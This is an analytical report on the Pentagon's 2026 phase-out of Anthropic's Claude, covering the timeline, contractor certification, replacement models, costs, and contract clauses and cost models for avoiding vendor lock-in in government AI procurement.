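Trump told civilian agencies to stop using Claude immediately but gave the Pentagon up to six months. Hegseth's post that evening declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security but said the company would continue to serve the department, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Two sources told CBS News that the military used Claude in the first strikes, though it wasn't clear how. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data platform that was finding and ranking targets in real time.

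The department's continued use of Claude is weak evidence about what officials believed, though critics could take it as proof that the department never really feared Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael had warned that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military, and a commander who believed that would not want the model involved in targeting. But the department had no replacement ready, and switching Claude off in the first week of a war would have carried its own risks.

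Anthropic didn't use the war as leverage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's priority was to avoid depriving troops of important tools "in the middle of major combat operations", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He also said the company and the Pentagon had discussed a smooth transition in case they couldn't agree.

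The formal designation set no timetable for removing Claude, a source told CBS News. The Pentagon's chief information officer set one in a memo dated March 6, which gave senior leaders throughout the military 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, according to TheNews' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. That made the deadline September 2. The memo went out on March 9, the day Anthropic sued.

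Officials soon admitted that the removal would be slow. On March 12, Michael said the department couldn't "just rip out" Claude, Parameter reported. Five days later the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On that estimate, more than a quarter of the six months would pass before the hardest part began.

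### What contractors had to do

Despite Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, the department wanted contractors only to certify that they weren't using Claude on Pentagon projects, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*. Amodei also read the supply chain risk designation narrowly and told customers they could keep using Claude for other work. By March 12, Michael was saying that the department wasn't telling companies what to do "so long as it's not in our supply chain", Parameter reported.

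The difference mattered to companies like Microsoft that sell Claude and also sell to the Pentagon. The Jerusalem Post reported that Microsoft decided to keep offering Claude to all its customers except the Pentagon, and to continue working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense.

Smaller companies were more cautious. Capital Brief reported that ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures were dropping Claude and that Lockheed Martin would probably follow. Companies had reason to switch even if they doubted that Hegseth's order was lawful. Suppose a drone startup earns $8 million a year from the Pentagon and would have to spend $50,000 to switch to another model. If its lawyers see a 5% chance of losing that income by keeping Claude, its expected loss is $400,000, eight times the cost of switching.

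For the same reason, probably few of these companies went back to Claude after the courts narrowed the order. They had already paid to switch, and returning would have meant paying again to use a supplier that the Pentagon still disliked.

Palantir couldn't stop using Claude as easily. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, acknowledged on March 12 that the company was still using the model, Parameter reported. Palantir had to keep Maven running during a war while it rebuilt the parts that depended on Claude. A general order to contractors therefore worked fastest at the companies that relied least on Claude.

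No public record seems to show how many contractors signed a certification or whether anyone checked. Checking would be difficult. An auditor could look for payments to Anthropic in a contractor's accounts, but a programmer's personal subscription wouldn't appear there.

### The arrival of other models

The Pentagon found a replacement within hours of the blacklisting, when OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks, according to Scientific American. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had just signed a petition asking their companies to take the same position as Anthropic, Axios reported. If the companies had agreed, the Pentagon would have been left mainly with xAI, which had recently agreed to put Grok on classified systems. Axios' sources doubted that Grok could fully replace Claude.

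Getting the new models into service took much longer. On June 8, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). That was more than three months after OpenAI signed and five weeks after the department announced agreements with eight companies.

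By September, Maven users had access to both ChatGPT and Grok. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that each model had different strengths "depending on the mission". He wanted several suppliers because the lead in AI can change from month to month, and a department with only one might be stuck with a model that had fallen behind. As Michael said, that is a good reason to have several models whatever one thinks of Anthropic. It is a weaker reason for excluding a leading developer, since that leaves fewer models to choose from.

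### How far the removal had gone

The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows. On September 10, Michael put the figure at about 90%. He said that "all" of the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would be finished by the end of the month, Vincent reported.

*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 90% as a share of the classified AI workload, but a workload can be measured in several ways. Suppose the hypothetical Fleet Repair Agency from earlier sections has 100 workflows and moves the 90 easiest. If the other ten handle 40% of all requests, the agency is 90% finished measured by workflows and 60% finished measured by requests. Michael didn't say which measure he was using. The June and September figures may not count the same thing, so the difference between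 them is a poor guide to how fast the work was going.

The courts did little to change the pace of the removal. Judge Rita Lin's ruling on August 27, exactly six months after Trump's order, struck down much of the campaign against Anthropic. But it left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasized. When the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's other designation on September 25, the department was already close to its own revised deadline.

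The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had finished removing Claude. A Pentagon official said that the department "has stopped using Anthropic's products", according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of BBC reporting. Former defense officials and contractors who had worked with the Pentagon on AI told the BBC that the military had used Claude until late September for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in operations against Iran.

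| Date in 2026 | Status of the removal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Claude is the only model on classified systems | Axios |
| March 17 | Replacement in the Iran operations is more than a month from starting | Stanley, in Bloomberg Government |
| June 8 | Tests of rival models on classified systems continue | Tech Times |
| June | At least two-thirds of AI workflows have moved | The Pentagon, in Fortune |
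| September 10 | About 90% has moved, including all work on Maven | Michael, in Vincent |
| Late September | The military is still using Claude, including against Iran | The BBC's sources, in Genbeta |
| October 5 | The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products | A Pentagon official, in Genbeta |

Most of these statements are compatible. Michael said in September that about a tenth of the work remained, so it isn't surprising that people were still using Claude two weeks later. The October 5 statement doesn't contradict the BBC's sources, who were describing the weeks before it.

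The accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. Michael said in early September that all of Maven had moved months earlier. Genbeta reports that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's end-of-August deadline, which would be around the start of October.

Michael's claim that the Palantir work had moved and a contractor's claim that Claude was still there could both be true. Palantir might have switched Maven's standard functions to new models by the summer, while individual units kept running their own tools on the platform that still used Claude.

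One account may also be wrong. Michael had promised a quick exit and had an obvious interest in reporting one. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and some had left the department, so their information may have been out of date. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, supported Michael's version in October when he told an interviewer that Claude had "already been replaced", but Stan's report of the interview doesn't make clear when that happened. Records of the requests that Maven sent to each model could show the timing, but neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has released them.

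It is also unclear why the department missed its deadline. Genbeta says that nobody has explained the delay. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the BBC's report, attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. That is plausible, but the article doesn't identify the systems. A delay of about five weeks is short for a government software project, and the Pentagon set the original date before it had tested a replacement.

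### What the change cost

The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a figure for the cost of removing Claude. The value of Anthropic's contract doesn't indicate that cost, because most of the expense was in other people's time. Maven alone reportedly had more than 20,000 users in 2025. If each lost two hours to learning a new model, the total would be 40,000 hours, or $2.4 million at $60 an hour. That is more than the roughly $2 million the Pentagon had publicly committed under its agreement with Anthropic. The two hours and the hourly rate are guesses, but the real cost was probably much higher because this estimate leaves out Palantir's engineering, security reviews and testing.

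Accounts differ on whether removing Claude hurt performance. Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great", and Sankar also saw no harm to operations. Genbeta reported that the BBC's sources described Claude as a fundamental tool for processing large amounts of information.

One official told Vincent in September that Claude at home was far faster than government systems. The same official also warned the department not to "oversell where we are". Another official called the technology "not perfect" but required staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once, partly so they would learn to use it. Neither official was comparing Claude with its replacement on classified systems.

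The people who spoke on the record had reasons to praise the change, and a handful of anonymous users can't represent a department of this size. Error rates from before and after the switch would be far more useful than either group's accounts, but the department hasn't released any. The claim that nothing was lost is therefore unproven, though it could be true, since the replacement models improved a great deal between March and September.

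### Whether it is over

By the three tests set out at the start, the removal is less complete than the October announcement implies.

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic is probably still legally in force. Axios reported in February that the Pentagon would move to sever the company's contract, but lawyers for the government later said in court that it had not terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The prototype agreement has a listed end date of July 2027. It may not require either side to do anything before then, in which case its survival is mostly a formality. Still, the Pentagon removed the product without ending the agreement it was bought under, which is the reverse of what usually happens when a contracting officer sends a termination notice.

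If the official's October 5 statement is right, the military appears to have stopped using Claude on its main classified systems. Taken literally, the statement also covers the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. The agency was reportedly still using Anthropic's Mythos model in June, and there has been no public account of it stopping altogether. Either the agency has also stopped using Anthropic's models or the statement had an unstated exception.

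An exception would fit Michael's comments on Mythos. In May, he said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but that Mythos was a "separate national security moment" for the whole government, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*. The model was unusually good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software, and he wanted the government's networks hardened. The government can study a model for that purpose without buying it for military planning. But it is awkward to argue that the government can't trust a company's products and also needs the company's help to secure its networks.

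The rest of the administration wasn't united behind the exclusion either. In early September, Michael had to reaffirm it after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Other agencies may therefore keep dealing with Anthropic, or return to it, whatever the Pentagon does.

Anthropic can clearly do without its agency contracts, which bring in less than 1% of its revenue. The Pentagon can do without Claude in Maven, where it now has several suppliers. But the government might not be able to give up Anthropic's cyber models without losing something it wants, at least until a rival offers an equivalent.

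### What made it easier, and what made it harder

Claude was easier for the Pentagon to replace because much of its most sensitive use ran through Palantir's software. Palantir and Amazon Web Services had brought the model onto the department's classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. When Palantir changed its product, thousands of users changed models too. If fifty contractors had each built Claude into a different system, the department would have needed fifty separate replacement projects.

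The partnership was less than 16 months old when Trump gave his order. Staff had built agents and habits around Claude, but they hadn't had time to retire all their older methods, and some could still go back to spreadsheets. After five more years of use, fewer people would have remembered how to do the job without it.

Anthropic also made the removal easier by offering to help with the move and continuing to supply the military in the meantime. By its own account, it could not switch off a model already running on the department's systems, so the Pentagon could take its time without relying entirely on the company's goodwill. The dispute would have been far more dangerous with a supplier that hosted the model itself and wanted to punish the department.

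Probably the biggest advantage was that several other companies sold models of similar quality and wanted the work.

The war made removing Claude harder because the people who relied on it most had the least time to test a replacement. Removal was also harder because no other model was in use on classified networks. The department could have avoided that second problem by starting to install another model in the fall of 2025, when its talks with Anthropic had already run into trouble, months before the final break. With a rival already approved and tested, it could have refused Anthropic's terms in February and moved its work elsewhere, instead of relying on the company through the first months of the war.

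## Writing contracts that can be ended

The Pentagon struggled to replace Claude mainly because it had no other model ready. An agency can deal with that kind of problem most easily before signing a contract, when it still has several bidders and the company hasn't yet built anything that only one customer wants.

### What an agency can ask for

Data, staff habits and the contract itself can each hold an agency back, so no single term is enough.

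| Measure | Lock-in it reduces | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several approved suppliers | Reliance on one model | A second subscription, approval and round of tests | The suppliers share a weakness, or staff use only one |
| Separable components | Reliance on one product for models, data and tools | Extra engineering | One company controls the links between the parts |
| Rights to data, prompts and test results | Mission-specific work that a new supplier would have to repeat | A higher price and perhaps fewer bidders | The agency owns something it can't use elsewhere |
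| Export in usable formats | Data connections | Regular trial imports | The files lack the structure that makes them useful |
| Help during a transition | Reliance on the supplier's cleared staff | Paying two suppliers at once | The engineers who know the system have left |
| Short terms | The legal obligation | More frequent purchasing | Renewal becomes automatic |
| Exit drills | Staff habits and forgotten uses | Staff time and slower work | Managers exempt the hardest tasks |

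An agency can own its custom AI work and still depend on the developer. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of a contract clause for AI, would have made the government the owner of its prompts, the model's outputs, its own test material and any custom version of the model. The June revision kept government ownership of data and custom work, according to PubKGroup. But the developer would still own the base model, and a custom version usually can't run without it, so the agency couldn't take that version to a competitor. The agency could much more easily reuse its test questions with a new developer.

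The early draft required exports in an open format, such as JSON, from which another system could rebuild the records and the relationships between them. An agency can check this by importing the files into another system. Suppose the Fleet Repair Agency exports 200,000 maintenance logs and finds that the files don't show which repair order belongs to which log. It would have all its data but be unable to use much of it. The draft also required suppliers to delete government data when the contract ended unless the government directed otherwise, so an agency should finish a trial import before the supplier deletes the data.

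An exit drill is a broader check. Twice a year, the agency could switch off Corvid's model for a day and run the same logs through another model. The agency would probably find uses that no contract lists, such as a spreadsheet that calls Corvid's model every night.

Short terms are easier to get but less effective. A one-year contract ends the legal obligation within a year, but it doesn't make the agency's prompts work any better on another model. It can also raise the price, because the supplier has less time to recover its setup costs.

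### Two clauses that ease a handover

A standard clause, FAR's *Continuity of Services* (1991), lets the contracting officer require the old supplier to help for up to 90 days after the contract expires. The supplier must train its successor, agree on a handover plan and keep enough experienced people on the job. It must also let the successor interview those employees, and must release any who want to move. The government reimburses reasonable costs and pays a proportionate share of the contract's profit.

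These terms suit classified AI work. The rewritten rules on service contracts in the *FAR Overhaul* mention work that needs special security clearances as a case where the clause may be appropriate. Officers must include it when a service is vital and they expect a difficult transition. Under the old wording, they could leave it out even then, as a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring shows. Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026) describes the policy on service contracts as not substantively changed, but removing officers' discretion to omit the clause in such cases might count as a substantive change.

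The standard clause covers contracts that expire, but its text doesn't mention termination. OPM's *Continuity of services* (2005), which the government's personnel office uses for insurance, covers both, even if the contractor terminates because the office hasn't paid its premiums on time. A defense agency could copy that wording, or it could give a few months' notice of termination and arrange the handover in the meantime. An agency that buys only a license to use a model may also need to write its own version, since the standard clause is meant for services.

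The six-month extension keeps the old service running while the agency finishes choosing a new one. FAR's *Option to Extend Services* (1999) lets the government require more of the same service at the contract's existing rates, adjusted only for official changes in labor rates. The government can extend more than once, for up to six months in total. The old FAR text that Crowell & Moring reproduces gives bid protests as a typical reason for an extension. Keeping the existing rates prevents the supplier from charging more once it knows the agency depends on it. Under DARS's *Evaluation*, a defense purchasing rule, officials include the price of the six months when they compare the original bids.

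Together, the two clauses can keep a supplier involved for about nine months after the planned end. If Corvid charges the Fleet Repair Agency $3 million a year, the six-month extension costs $1.5 million, and up to 90 days of paid handover can follow. That gives the agency time to approve and test a replacement. But its staff may keep building workflows around Corvid's model, and managers who know they can extend have less reason to start looking early.

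Corvid has no say in the extension, so a company in its position that objected to how an agency was using its model could have to keep supplying it for months. The company might ask for a term that limits any extension to existing uses. The agency would lose some flexibility but could keep its service running.

### Federal rules on lock-in

OMB Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires federal AI contracts to address vendor lock-in. It suggests terms on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and clear pricing. The requirements apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to options that agencies exercise on older contracts after that date.

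When agencies run independent tests, the memorandum requires them to use data that they define themselves and that the supplier should not be able to see. They can then use the same tests on any replacement. When comparing bids, agencies can favor suppliers that offer no bulk discounts and set no minimum spending, because both encourage a customer to concentrate its business with one supplier. The Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, by contrast, includes discounts that grow with volume.

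The memorandum lets each agency choose its protections, so a vague promise to transfer knowledge might satisfy it. Its instructions for closing out a contract start when the agency decides not to extend the contract. That is late if staff have spent a year building the product into their work, and it is little help when an official wants to remove a supplier immediately.

M-25-22 also excludes the contracts that are hardest to unwind. It doesn't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system. The second exclusion depends on the system, not the department, so the memorandum probably covers a chatbot that Pentagon staff use for routine office work but not a model inside Maven. For Maven, the Pentagon has to rely on its own AI strategy and whatever terms its contracts contain.

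GSA has since put some of these ideas into a contract clause on large language models, which took effect on October 19, 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. Under the clause, the government can suspend use of a model at any time and run its own automated tests. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance.

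The early draft called for 30 days of access to both the old and new versions of a model before a major change. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the final clause still includes notice of changes, access to the next model, and testing by the buyer. This helps an agency that is staying with the same supplier. An agency moving to a competitor needs a similar overlap and would probably have to negotiate it separately.

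The clause may also make the contractor pay for removing its product if the government terminates an order for cause. Will reports that GSA capped this liability at 25% of the order. On a $4 million order, the contractor would owe at most $1 million, and the agency would have to cover anything above that.

The law firm Alston & Bird described the June draft as meant for GSA's government-wide contracts. A defense office that orders through one of those contracts could therefore get these protections, but the clause would not automatically apply to the prototype agreements the Pentagon negotiated itself.

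The clause may also miss some developers that supply a model through another company, because its obligations now pass to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Bruce Andrews, an Nvidia executive, had argued that the obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That is reasonable for the maker of a freely available model, which can't control who uses it. But the rule might not cover a developer that gives its model to a prime contractor and never sees the government's data. Anthropic says it was in roughly that position on classified networks.

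Suppliers bear much of the burden of these protections. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the revised draft's narrower license but asked GSA to narrow the government's ownership rights further, phase in the clause and reduce the paperwork. Contractors benefit from weaker obligations, but agencies should still take the paperwork complaint seriously, because a clause that drives bidders away leaves agencies with fewer alternatives when they want to switch suppliers.

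### What a company can ask for

A company can also limit its exposure, though some of its options make its product less attractive to the government.

| Measure | Lock-in it reduces | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on defense revenue | Reliance on the income | Sales the company turns down | The company counts only direct contracts |
| A separate public-sector unit | Cleared staff and secure buildings | Duplicate staff and systems | The government acts against the whole company |
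| Agreed exit terms | The duty to continue | A lower price or a lost bid | The parties disagree over whether the terms apply |
| A product with many possible customers | Mission-specific investment | Weaker performance on one agency's tasks | The agency later demands an exclusive version |

Suppose Corvid, which has $50 million in revenue in the earlier example, limits defense sales to 10% of revenue. Its direct sales to agencies are well under the limit, but sales through prime contractors bring the total exactly to it, so the company would have to turn down the next defense order.

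Such a limit is unrealistic for a very small company. Stone reported in April 2026 that the break with Anthropic had brought a surge of military and investor interest to startups such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. One contract could provide most of a startup's income and reassure commercial customers that its product is safe, so some dependence at first may help the company become more independent later.

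A public-sector unit with its own cleared staff and secure rooms is easier to close or sell than work spread throughout a company. Such a unit wouldn't have protected Anthropic from Hegseth's February order, which covered all of the company's business with military suppliers. The unit's managers would also have a personal reason to argue against leaving defense work.

Exit terms are more useful if they address the government's fear of losing a model during an operation. Corvid might ask for the right to leave on 180 days' notice if the agency wanted to use its model for something the contract didn't list. In return, it could promise to support the existing uses during the notice period and to train the contractor that replaces it. The agency might still refuse or want a discount, and the terms wouldn't protect Corvid from an order under the Defense Production Act.

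Corvid shouldn't rely on its published usage policy for this right. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the GSA clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service. The company would need to negotiate an exception before signing.

The two sides' interests conflict most over custom models. GSA's early draft reserved these for the government's exclusive use. That would protect government secrets, but the developer couldn't sell the models to anyone else. Corvid could instead leave its model unchanged and put the agency's knowledge into prompts and reference files that the agency owns. This setup might read maintenance logs less accurately than a specially trained model, but either side could end the contract more easily.

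### What a second supplier costs

Keeping another supplier ready is like buying insurance. Suppose that, without preparation, the Fleet Repair Agency would need six months to replace Corvid, with delayed repairs costing $1.5 million a month and emergency engineering and security work adding $1 million. With a second supplier ready, the disruption would last one month and require no emergency work. Keeping that supplier ready would cost $600,000 a year: $300,000 for a small subscription, $150,000 to keep the security approval current and $150,000 for tests and drills.

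| $ million | No second supplier | Second supplier ready |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of readiness | 0 | 0.60 |
| Delayed repairs after an unplanned exit | 9.00 | 1.50 |
| Emergency work | 1.00 | 0 |
| Total cost of an unplanned exit | 10.00 | 1.50 |
| Expected yearly cost with a 10% chance of exit | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Expected yearly cost with a 5% chance of exit | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The agency should pay for the second supplier if it thinks the yearly chance of an unplanned exit is above about 7% ($600,000 divided by the $8.5 million it would save). Few agencies could estimate that chance precisely. An agency that used the model only to summarize documents would lose much less than $1.5 million a month, so it could reasonably go without a second supplier.

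Having a second supplier could also lower the price Corvid charges. If preparation cut the switching cost in the earlier renewal example from $1.2 million to $200,000, the agency could save up to $1 million at renewal. That saving might pay for the second supplier even if Corvid never left.

But the calculation assumes that the second supplier would be available when the agency needed it. If a third of the problems that removed Corvid also removed its rival, the expected yearly cost with a 10% chance of exit would rise from $750,000 to $1.03 million, slightly more than the cost of making no preparations.

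### Whether several models make the Pentagon less dependent

Emil Michael called relying on one model a mistake and told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon's "number one idea" was to get several. Having several should make any one developer easier to drop. Maven users already have ChatGPT and Grok, so the Pentagon could probably remove either one faster than it removed Claude.

However, the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements can't all replace one another, because they include cloud companies and a chipmaker as well as developers. Some of them also depend on each other. Two models that run in the same data center will both stop if it fails. The startups seeking defense work may also add less variety than one would expect from their number, if their products use one of the large developers' models.

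Having several suppliers also makes it easier for the military to give more of its work to AI, which increases its dependence on the industry. The military can replace one developer with another, but it may no longer have the analysts and older software that did the work before. The Pentagon depends on many other industries too, and when one company refuses a customer, its competitors usually want the business, as OpenAI did in February. The greater danger is that several developers refuse the same thing at once, as the employees who petitioned Google and OpenAI in February wanted. Having several suppliers would then help the Pentagon much less.

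The shared platform is a more immediate weakness, because losing Palantir could cut off every model in Maven at once, and each new model gives the Pentagon another reason to stay with the company. Keeping a complete second platform ready would probably be too expensive. It would be cheaper for the Pentagon to secure the rights to its data connections and workflows, and to practice running a few essential tasks outside Maven.

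The Pentagon also wants every supplier to accept all lawful uses. Common terms make switching easier, because staff can move a task to another model without checking whether its developer forbids the work. But they exclude any developer that won't accept them, even if it has the best model. For its own contracts, GSA first drafted a clause requiring a license for "any lawful Government purpose", but softened that requirement in its June revision, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

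A developer that accepts the Pentagon's terms may find it hard to add limits later, since the Pentagon can move the disputed work to a competitor. Supporters of the policy would see that as a benefit. A company that wants limits has the best chance of getting them before it signs, though even then the Pentagon can choose a competitor that doesn't ask for any.
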